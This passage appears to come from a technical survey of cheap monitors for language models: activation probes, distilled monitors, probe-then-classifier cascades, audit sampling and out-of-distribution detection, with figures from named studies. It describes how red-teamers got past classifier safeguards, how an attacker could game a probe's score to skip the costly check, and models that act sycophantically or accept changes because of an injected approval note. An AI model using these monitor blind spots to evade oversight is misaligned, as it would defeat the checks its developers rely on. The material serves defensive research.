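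This result means that much of the probe's score comes from what a question is about. A monitor that relied only on the subject would assign the same risk to a question about a famous scientist's birthplace as to one about her second cousin's name. The result doesn't show that the probe only detects words, because the model's familiarity with a name can also affect the activations.

### Tools that describe activations in words

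Text-only predictors also match tools that translate activations into words. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Claude received the transcript and the proposed edit, and in some trials it could also query one of three tools that describe activations.

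None of the tools improved Claude's predictions for either model tested, and replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of such edits. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own.

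*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why reading only the text compares so well with reading activations. A model given only the original text answered factual questions about it at least as well on average as two methods that used activations. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and on most tasks, answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as those from the better activation method. So a tool can appear to report a model's internal state when it is only recovering the prompt.

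These findings are weaker evidence against a distilled monitor, because it is trained directly on the verdict it has to predict. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues studied have also helped when researchers had fine-tuned a model to hide something. In those cases, the hidden subject appears in the activations but not in the prompt.

### Does the original run contain anything extra?

The most direct test for trained monitors is *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026), which examines whether the run that produced a behaviour leaves useful information that the same model doesn't recompute when it processes similar text.

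Their first task concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters classified the writers of online forum anecdotes as in the wrong or not, without writing out any reasoning. Each prompt included a hint, such as the user's opinion that the writer was at fault. The researchers kept only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Finding the true label requires a second run of the model, so this is a small-scale example of extra computation that a monitor could replace.

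In the second task, two of the models acted as agents that reviewed proposed code changes. A note in the retrieved data said that a human had already approved the change and told the model to accept it. The monitor had to predict whether a model that accepted the change would have rejected it without the note. The two larger models each accepted or rejected almost every change, so they gave no balanced data for this task.

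#### An adapter that reads stored computation

The monitor was an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer can switch on or off. It uses LoRA, the method behind the LoRA probes for invented details, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix W:

h′ = (W + m (α/R) B A) h

Here h is the input, h′ is the output, R is the width of the thin matrices B and A, and α is a scaling constant. The switch m is 0 during the conversation and 1 from a special monitoring token onwards. With R = 1, as in the main experiments, B and A together add only 8,192 numbers for a square matrix W with 4,096 rows, which itself contains 16.8 million.

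After the model's answer, the researchers appended a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" and trained the adapter to make the model answer yes or no correctly. The adapter was off during the conversation, so the KV cache held the unmodified model's computations. The adapter could use every layer and token in that cache, so the researchers didn't have to choose where to put a probe. This method still takes far more computation than a linear probe. A 14-billion-parameter model needs about 560 billion operations to process a 20-token question.

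To check that the adapter could detect something absent from the text, Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to one activation in some runs and subtracted it in others. Adapters learned to distinguish the two kinds of run, although the transcripts contained no clue.

#### Four versions of the same conversation

Running exactly the same tokens again would reproduce almost the same activations, so each control had to change something. The researchers trained and tested separate monitors on four versions of each conversation:

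- **Original:** the conversation that produced the behaviour.
- **Paraphrase:** a reworded prompt with the same meaning, followed by the original answer. In the agent task, the retrieved data also had a different format.
- **Reformatted:** the original words packed into a single user message, with tags to mark who wrote what.
- **Replay:** the original words and turns after a system prompt, which told the model that this was a replay of a completed conversation.

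All four monitors predicted the behaviour in the original run. The researchers also tested two methods that needed no adapter. In one, they put the monitoring question to the untrained model. In the other, they used the answer-logit margin, which compares the probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run:

margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(hinted answer)

If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 0.95, the margin is −2.94. At 0.55, the margin is −0.20, and the hint is more likely to have changed the model's answer. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

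| Method | Sycophancy, Qwen3 14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3 32B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 12B | Sycophancy, Gemma 4 31B | Agent, Qwen3 14B | Agent, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer-logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
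| Replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Most of the performance remains without the original computation. The original monitors beat the strongest of the three controls in every column, but only by 0.004 to 0.014, and for Gemma 4 12B on sycophancy the lead could be due to chance. Paraphrasing reduced performance more, by up to 0.10, perhaps because the label depends on how the model responds to the exact wording.

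The margin is an impressive baseline, given that it takes only one subtraction to compute. It beat the paraphrase monitor for all four models on sycophancy and had the highest score for Gemma on the agent task, though the Gemma result may be due to chance. For Qwen on the agent task, it barely beat guessing. It is also much better suited to a choice between two one-token answers than to a long conversation.

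The original monitors' small lead shows that the original run contains little that a second run lacks. It doesn't show that a small text classifier would do as well, because the reformatted and replay monitors use fresh activations from the same large model, which can recompute much of what it computed the first time. The second run also requires another full pass through the conversation, whereas the original activations already exist.

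#### Cases where the original run helps more

Following Ashuach and colleagues, Oldfield and colleagues looked separately at cases in which paraphrasing changed the label, which made up about 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test sets. In each, the model followed the hint under both wordings, but its answers without the hint differed between the wordings. These cases are probably borderline, and every method did worse on them. The margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The original monitors did best for every model, often with a noticeably larger lead than on the full test. All the monitors compared here processed the original wording, so a misleading paraphrase can't explain the lead.

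The original activations also helped Qwen3 14B's monitor predict whether a particular hint would have changed the model's answer when the model had answered without a hint. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on reading activations produced while a hint is influencing the model. The study doesn't establish what causes the advantage.

### Where activations beat a word counter

Several studies find a clear advantage for activations over text, though its size depends on the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting sentiment from activations and 0.83 from TF-IDF, which handles phrases such as "not bad" poorly. For detecting when a model's reasoning commits it to deception, *The Point of No Return* (2026) found that TF-IDF performed near chance while activations carried a useful signal. The gap was smaller in *Dissociating the Internal Representations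 of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), where TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes for sycophantic responses from Gemma 3 12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording to test whether probes could identify which capability each one required. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings. This lead is more convincing than one on ordinary requests, because a probe that relied on the wording should have been misled too.

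*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) is the closest example to a distilled monitor. The researchers had GPT-5-Nano label conversations under a company's written policy. They then trained probes on the activations of existing safety classifiers, which are language models, to predict when a classifier's verdict would conflict with those labels. The system reversed the verdict when the estimated chance of a conflict was above one half.

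Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe conversations that the classifiers had missed. A TF-IDF version trained on the same labels, with the data split in the same way, caught 7% to 56%, at least 21.6 percentage points less than the probe in every combination. A version that used only the classifier's own score also caught fewer than the probe in all six.

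The large gap is good evidence that the probes do more than count words. It isn't evidence that they use information absent from the text, and Sandoval and Topcu don't say that it is. GPT-5-Nano had only the text, so the text contained everything needed to predict its verdict. The activations come from a language model that has already interpreted the conversation, while TF-IDF starts from word counts. The researchers also didn't tune the text version's training setting, so a better text classifier might close part of the gap.

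### Text classifiers as a fair rival

A developer with a distilled monitor should compare it with text classifiers trained on the same verdicts and tuned with the same care. The comparison should include at least one classifier stronger than TF-IDF, such as a small fine-tuned language model. It should also include test cases from new sources and pairs of texts in which a small change in wording reverses the label.

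If TF-IDF does as well as the probe on those cases, the developer has little reason to use activations. TF-IDF needs a few hundred operations for a 100-word answer, fewer than a linear probe needs for one activation. It also works on models the developer can reach only through a provider's interface, and its inputs keep the same meaning when the developer replaces the monitored model.

If only a stronger text classifier can match the probe, the advantage of using activations is that it takes less compute. An embedder with 22.7 million parameters needs about 4.5 billion operations to process 100 tokens, while a linear probe needs 800,000 to score all of them. The probe reuses an interpretation of the text that the monitored model has already computed, which is a good reason to use one even if the activations contain no information that can't be inferred from the text.

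Probes trained on labels based on agreement among a model's samples may do more than save computation, because those labels depend on the model as well as the question. A developer can test this by adapting Ashuach and colleagues' design to compare probes on two models' activations, using only questions that one model answers consistently and the other doesn't.

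## Sending doubtful cases back to the costly check

A probe that isn't accurate enough to replace a costly check can still be used to decide when to run it. In a cascade, the probe scores every case and the service sends, or escalates, some of them to the check. The check then runs on live traffic again, but only on a small part of it.

A cascade can use one or two thresholds on the monitor's score. With one threshold, the service escalates every case that scores above it and treats the rest as harmless. With two, the service accepts the monitor's classification for very high and very low scores and escalates the cases in between.

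With one threshold, every request the probe flags goes to the check, so no user gets a refusal on the probe's score alone. A flagged harmless request only waits a little longer while the check runs, so the developer can set the threshold low and accept false alarms on 5% or 10% of traffic. With two thresholds, the system refuses requests above the upper one without running the check. This saves compute on blatant cases, but the system also refuses any harmless request that scores that high, even though the check might have cleared it.

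### What a cascade costs

The average cost per case has two parts:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the monitor, c₂ is the cost of the check, and f is the share of cases that the service escalates. Suppose the probe adds 0.1% to the compute of the model it guards, the check is a classifier that adds 25%, and the service escalates 5% of cases:

0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35%

This is about a nineteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. The second stage uses nearly all of it, so even a probe that used no compute would only lower the total to 1.25%, while escalating 10% of cases would raise it to 2.6%.

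*StepShield* (2026) describes a cascade whose first stage is free. Fixed text-matching rules score each step an AI agent takes, and a language model judges only the steps that score between 0.40 and 0.80. Those make up 25.8% of steps, so the cascade saves 74.2% of the cost of having the model judge every step. Saving more would require rules that put fewer steps in that range.

Some checks take too much compute even when the service runs them only on doubtful cases. Sampling ten extra answers takes about ten times as much compute as the original answer, so escalating 5% of answers would add 50% to the service's compute. To keep the added compute at 1.35%, the service could escalate only one answer in 800.

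### What the first stage misses

With one threshold, the cascade catches a harmful request only if both stages flag it, so their detection rates multiply. If the probe flags 95% of harmful requests and the check catches 96% of those it receives, the cascade catches:

0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, or about 91%

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 50 score too low on the monitor to reach the costly check, which misses 38 of the other 950. A perfect check would catch those 38 but none of the 50.

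For a distilled monitor, this ceiling depends on how many of the original check's flags the monitor reproduces. In work by Zhang and colleagues, Claude's self-assessment matched 78% of a stronger classifier's flags. If a service sent the classifier only the conversations that the self-assessment flagged, the pair would catch at most 78% of what the classifier would catch alone. The developer could lower the self-assessment's threshold to catch more, but would then send more harmless conversations to the classifier.

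The main advantage of sending only doubtful cases to the check is a low rate of false alarms, because the rates of the two stages multiply. If the monitor sends 5% of harmless requests to the check and the check wrongly flags 1% of those, the service refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests.

Suppose the cascade uses two thresholds, and 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests score above the upper one, 350 fall in the middle and 50 score below the lower one. The check can no longer overturn the probe's correct verdicts on the 600, so the cascade catches 600 + 0.96 × 350 = 936. The 50 low-scoring requests still get through, and the developer won't find out unless it audits unflagged traffic.

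### How cheap the first stage can be

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared several possible first stages at Anthropic for recognising prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained every monitor on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, which Claude models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 generated ones and 2,500 that human testers had used to get harmful responses from another model.

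Some monitors were dedicated classifiers of different sizes, built from smaller models in the same family as the guarded model. Others reused the guarded model's own computation. These included probes and a copy of the model's last layer retrained as a classifier, which adds only one layer's worth of compute.

The table lists each monitor's compute as a share of the guarded model's compute. The ranking uses a version of AUROC that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lower rates.

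| Monitor | Added compute | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than the extra-small classifier |
| Probe, exponential moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the small and medium classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the small and medium classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About level with the large classifier |
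| Extra-small classifier | 0.6% | |
| Small classifier | 2% | |
| Medium classifier | 9% | |
| Large classifier | 25% | |

Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret, so three of the compute figures are only illustrative, but the retrained layer did about as well as a classifier that used roughly six times as much compute. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The retrained layers did better on unfamiliar prompts than their scores on familiar ones would suggest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the layers build on a larger model.

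In the two-stage tests, the second stage was a full-size copy of the guarded model trained as a classifier. Running the moving-average probe or the retrained layer first cut compute more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. Under the formula, a tenfold saving leaves room to escalate 9.9% of harmless prompts with the probe but only 5.75% with the retrained layer, because the layer itself uses 4.25% of the full-size classifier's compute, out of the 10% available. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the probe was better when the compute budget was less than 5% of what the full-size classifier uses.

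These results don't cover attackers who adapt to the monitors. The human testers had been trying to get past other classifiers on other models, and had no access to the probes.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues turned the idea into a complete safeguard for Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared four systems:

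- **Last generation:** one classifier for prompts and another for answers.
- **Single classifier:** one language model that judges each answer together with its prompt.
- **Two classifiers in a cascade:** a language model about a third of the size of the second stage screens everything and escalates about 10%.
- **Probe first:** a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens everything and escalates about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

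Paid testers tried to get past each system. The researchers counted a single attack as a serious vulnerability if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
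| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe-first system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Part of that saving came from switching to a newer, more efficient classifier, which cut compute threefold before any cascade was added. The last step, from 27.8 to 3.5, closely follows the formula for a cascade's compute. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first stage used 77% of the compute, and running the second stage on 10% of traffic accounted for the other 6.4. Running the second stage on 5.5% of traffic would use 3.5, which matches the final system's total because the probe's own compute is negligible. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the safeguard would add roughly 1% to the compute of Claude Opus 4.

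The second stage doesn't discard the probe's score. The system combines the raw totals from the probe and the classifier, before the sigmoid turns them into probabilities:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the probe's fairly high score almost cancels the classifier's stronger "harmless" score. In earlier tests on recorded attacks, averaging the probe with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of classifiers did. The researchers chose the best weights using the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

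The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on a month of live traffic, in which fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original system's published 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the researchers' own version of that system, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

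Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-first system, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions. This is reassuring, but a single vulnerability is too little data to rank the systems. At the last-generation rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers had also changed four of the questions and the rewards since testing the first two systems. A safer conclusion is that using a probe as the first stage did no obvious harm to security. Human testing also has limits. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated system had, within two days, matched or beaten the best human results against three later generations of its biological-weapons classifiers.

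### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-means probe with a Gemini model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. Gemini judges the prompts that score between the thresholds, and the probe decides the rest. To choose the thresholds, they started with Gemini judging every prompt, then moved prompts to the probe from either end of its score range, each time picking the end where avoiding a Gemini call added the least error. Because false alarms on ordinary traffic count for more than missed attacks, the best range to send to Gemini may not be centred on the probe's usual threshold.

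Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using the probe alone (2.6%) or Flash alone (2.0%). Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These two results probably come from different thresholds. If prompts are equally long, consulting Flash on 8% of them costs about a twelfth as much as always consulting it, while a fiftieth of the cost corresponds to consulting it on about 2%.

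The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement over Flash is uncertain, but the saving is much clearer. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending. With each language model, error eventually rose again as the cascade escalated more prompts, because the model's wrong answers were replacing correct ones from the probe.

### Cascades in newer products

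OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that runs while the model is writing. In the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers read activations for signs of harmful content about biology or cybersecurity. When one flags the text, the service pauses it, and a separate language model trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules decides whether to block it or let it continue. A second cascade first sorts conversations by topic and escalates a conversation if any topic classifier flags it. Using several classifiers this way reduces misses at the first stage but sends more harmless conversations to the second.

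On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. AISI found ways around the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours, though it had more information about the system than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the problems AISI reported, but AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones.

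Anthropic appears to have kept its two-stage design. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the safeguards against cyber misuse in Claude Opus 5 run a probe on all traffic and a trained language model on the flagged conversations. A developer that uses a probe as the first stage still has to choose how cautious to be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wide safety margin for that model's cyber classifiers, so they will keep blocking some harmless requests.

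Cascades can also have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five layers for monitoring AI agents inside the company: activation probes, a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and people. Longer chains make resource-intensive investigation practical, but they also miss more real problems. If each of the four automated layers passed on 95% of the real problems it received, only about 81% would reach people.

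### Which probes learned from a costly check

These cascades all save money in the same way, but their probes didn't all learn from a costly check's verdicts.

| Probe | Source of its labels | Distilled from a costly check? |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025 | Synthetic prompts, written to be harmful or harmless | No |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 | Scores from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes |
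| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, live trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not specified | Unknown |
| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini | Experts' labels, ordinary traffic and synthetic conversations | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Not specified | Unknown |

Only the Claude Sonnet 4 experiments clearly involve distillation, and in them synthetic labels worked about as well as distilled ones. The products therefore show that a probe makes a good first stage, but they don't show that distilled labels are necessary. Distilled labels matter more when a developer can't generate examples with known answers, as with factual errors in a model's own responses.

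### Why a cascade can beat its stronger member

A weak monitor can improve a strong one if they make different mistakes. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful and 1,000,000 harmless requests. The check alone catches 96% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. With a low threshold, the probe escalates 99.5% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones to the check.

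| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check on everything | 960 | 10,000 |
| Cascade, unrelated mistakes | 955 | 1,000 |
| Cascade, mistakes that coincide | 960 | 10,000 |
| Cascade, unrelated mistakes, 300 harmful requests disguised from the probe | 669 | 1,000 |

If the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the check's, the probe removes nine-tenths of the check's false alarms and loses only five detections. The developer could then make the check more sensitive and still flag far fewer harmless requests than before. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give this explanation for cascades that slightly outperformed their full-size classifier. If the probe instead escalates every harmless request that the check would wrongly flag, and misses only attacks that the check would also miss, the cascade saves money but is no more accurate.

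The case in the last row is the main danger. An attacker who learns to get low scores from the probe avoids the check entirely, so good results on a fixed test set may not last.

Distillation might make the monitor and the costly check more likely to make the same mistakes, since a student copies its teacher's systematic errors. The evidence from Claude is encouraging. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores correlated with each other, although all of them had learned from similar data. Reading a different model's activations may have been enough to make the probe's mistakes different.

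OpenAI's test results suggest that mistakes can also overlap heavily. Its system caught 74.9% of the difficult cybersecurity cases from the prompt, 79.8% from the answer, and 80.6% overall. If the overall figure counts cases flagged by either check, checking the prompt as well as the answer added only 0.8 percentage points. With unrelated misses, the overall figure would have been about 95%.

### Escalating the cases where the check would help

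Escalating cases with middle scores makes sense only if those are the cases the check would correct. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) give two examples where this condition failed, both from the task of recognising high-stakes conversations. They compared their method with the rule McKenzie and colleagues used, which escalates a fixed share of each batch, starting with those scoring nearest the middle of the ranking.

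In one example, the probe correctly gave a report on a wrist scan a low score of 0.05. The rule escalated the report anyway, and the stronger model wrongly scored it at nearly 1. In the other, the probe wrongly scored a question about damaging someone's car as clearly low-stakes. That score was too extreme for the rule to escalate the question to the stronger model, which would have corrected the mistake.

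Pona and colleagues therefore measure what an escalation is worth:

value = (probability the check gives the true label) − (probability the probe gives it)

The value is about −0.95 for the scan and +1 for the question about the car. Computing it requires the true label, so they calculated it in advance for a set of labelled examples and trained a second probe to predict the value from the activations. This is also distillation, but the second probe predicts when the check is worth running instead of predicting its result.

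The tests used probes on Llama 3.2 1B and a budget that allowed at most 35% of cases to be escalated. With Gemma 3 27B as the check, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the older rule. With a check that was worse than the probe, the gain was 6.6 points. In that case the method stopped at about 35% even when the budget allowed 80%, because escalating more did not help, while the older rule always uses its whole budget.

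The method also uses a statistical test to choose a threshold at which the cascade is likely to meet a target on new data. With a target of 80% accuracy, thresholds chosen this way fell short in 5.6% of 500 trials, compared with 43.6% for thresholds chosen only because they met the target on the calibration data. However, using the test raised the average share of cases escalated from 21% to 45%, and in about a third of the trials no threshold passed. The guarantee also holds only if live traffic resembles the calibration data, and attackers have a strong incentive to make it differ.

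The comparison with the older rule isn't quite fair, because the second probe was trained on 1,380 labelled examples from the same sources as the test, while the first was trained only on synthetic conversations. McKenzie and colleagues had found that just 256 labelled examples from the test's sources could raise a probe's performance above that of every judge they tested. A developer with that many labels should probably retrain the first probe before adding a second, and then see how many cases still need the check.

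## Finding the monitor's failures once it is in use

Someone usually notices a false alarm, because a user complains about a refusal or the oversight check overturns the flag. But a missed case gets a low score, so nobody looks at it again, and a cascade doesn't send it to the oversight check.

Developers can look for the monitor's misses by continuing to run the original oversight check on an audit sample, a small share of the exchanges that the monitor did not flag. The sample size needed depends on how rare the misses are and what scores the monitor gives them.

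### How many audits it takes to see one miss

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor misses a fifth of those. That makes 100 harmful exchanges and 20 misses a day, or about one miss in every 50,000 unflagged exchanges. If the developer audits n unflagged exchanges at random, the chance of including at least one miss is:

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^n

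For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, n must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/50,000), or about 150,000. That sample contains three misses on average, which is enough to show that misses happen but not to measure how often. Estimating the rate to within about 20% either way takes around 100 misses, or five million audits.

Auditing the exchanges that score just below the monitor's threshold can shorten the search. Suppose the top 1% of unflagged scores contains 90% of the misses. That band holds about 10,000 exchanges a day and 18 of the 20 misses, or one miss per 556 exchanges, so about 1,700 audits give the same 95% chance of finding at least one miss as 150,000 random audits. If the check adds 25% to the model's compute on each audited exchange, 1,700 audits per million exchanges add 0.04% to the service's total compute, and 150,000 add almost 4%. If the check samples ten extra answers,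 the increases are 1.7% and 150%.

But audits of the band cannot test the assumption behind it. If only 10% of the misses were in the band, 1,700 audits there would find no misses about 70% of the time, and the developer might conclude that the monitor was working well while 18 misses a day with lower scores went undetected. Low-scoring misses are also more worrying, because they include harm in wording that was absent from the monitor's training data and mistakes that the monitor learned from the costly check.

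Some audits therefore have to sample at random from all unflagged traffic. If n of these audits find no misses, the true miss rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At a miss rate of r, the chance of finding no misses in n audits is (1 − r)^n, which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. For example, if 3,000 audits find no misses, then with 95% confidence, fewer than one unflagged exchange in 1,000 is a miss.

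This is a weak guarantee for rare harm, since it still allows almost 1,000 misses a day. Uniform audits are better at catching large failures that nobody thought to look for. If the monitor stopped detecting factual errors in a language that makes up 1% of traffic, and a fifth of the answers in that language were wrong, 3,000 audits would find about six wrong answers. The bound also tightens as audits accumulate without finding a miss. Fifty such days at 3,000 audits a day bring it down to one in 50,000, provided that the model, the monitor and the traffic have stayed much the same.

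To combine the two samples, the developer weights each miss by the number of exchanges it represents. The developer audited 1,700 of the 10,000 exchanges in the band, so a miss found there represents about six exchanges. Only 3,000 of the other 990,000 were audited, so a miss found among them represents 330. Because a single miss from this second sample changes the estimated total so much, it is more useful as a reason to search for similar cases than as a measurement.

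### When the auditor is wrong

The costly check also makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, its false alarms outnumber the real misses it finds. If the check wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, 1,700 audits of the band produce about 17 false alarms and three real misses, which a person can review in an afternoon. The 150,000 random audits produce 1,500 false alarms and three real misses, so a developer who counted every flag as a miss would overestimate the miss rate about 500-fold.

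Reviewing only the cases that the check flags misses the errors that the check and the monitor share. An audit that uses the check that supplied the training labels measures how closely the monitor matches that check, not whether its output is correct. If the check is agreement among samples, for example, a confident error passes both the monitor and the audit. Some exchanges therefore need review by people, or by a search for evidence, regardless of the check's result. By the same rule of 3/n, finding no errors in 300 such reviews would put an upper bound of 1% on the share of errors.

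### Correcting many cheap verdicts with a few trusted ones

A developer may have verdicts from the monitor on 100,000 answers but human labels for only 1,000. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. The attitude behind it, in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), is to accept that a model judge is biased and correct for the bias statistically, instead of trying to build a better judge. The same arithmetic works for a distilled monitor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator as:

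estimate = p − (1/m) Σ_j (ŷ_j − y_j)

Here p is the share of all answers that the automated method labels wrong, and m is the number of answers with human labels. For the j-th human-labeled answer, ŷ_j is the automated label and y_j is the human label, where 1 means wrong and 0 means right. The formula subtracts the sum, which measures how much the automated labels overstate the error rate.

Suppose the monitor flags 12% of the 100,000 answers. People label a random sample of 1,000 answers, of which the monitor flagged 130. They find that 30 of those flags were false and that the monitor missed 10 wrong answers, so 110 of the 1,000 were wrong. The error rate estimated from the human labels alone is therefore 11%. The correction is (130 − 110)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, so the combined estimate is 12% − 2% = 10%. This is lower than 11% because the monitor flagged a larger share of the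 sample (13%) than of all the answers (12%), so the sample probably also had a larger share of wrong answers.

The combined estimate is also more precise. If the true rate is 10%, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points with the human labels alone and 0.64 with the monitor's verdicts added. Reaching 0.64 with human labels alone would take about 2,200 of them. A more general version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the monitor's verdicts by a weight λ wherever they appear. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the verdicts are badly biased. Here, a λ of about 0.73 would lower the standard error to 0.57 points.

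The labelled answers must be a random sample of the same traffic, including flagged answers, or the developer must reweight them. The method also helps little when harm is rare. In the service with one harmful exchange in 10,000, a monitor that catches 80% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones raises far more false alarms than there are real cases. As a result, the basic formula has about a hundred times the variance of the human labels alone. Even with the best λ, the variance would be less than 1% lower than with the human labels alone. Developers can use the estimator for common failures, such as invented facts, and search for rare ones with targeted audits.

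### Inputs unlike the training data

Some warning signs need no labels at all. A monitor is less trustworthy on inputs that differ from its training data, so a developer can measure how unusual each input is. Mahalanobis distance does this with activations:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average activation in the training data, and Σ records how much each number in those activations varies and how the numbers vary together. If an activation were a single number with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 would be at a distance of 3. An alternative measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on ordinary conversations predicts the words of a new conversation poorly.

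Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested both signals on seven kinds of failure that were left out of the monitors' training data. They built the monitors by fine-tuning language models as safety classifiers on about 85,000 conversations. The table gives the share of failures caught by classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column is for harmless conversations translated into Swahili.

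| Monitor | Jailbreaks | Extreme sycophancy | Hidden tool use | Insecure code | Average of all seven | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 46.3% | 49.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Five classifiers, highest score | 48.4% | 48.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 58.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 53.8% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
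| With both | 70.0% | 59.9% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues' published averages are higher, rising from 38.8% to 45.7%, because they also include familiar kinds of harm. Either way, the gain is about seven or eight points, which is large compared with the effect of model size. Among their Qwen2.5 classifiers, the best combination built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a plain classifier about twenty times larger.

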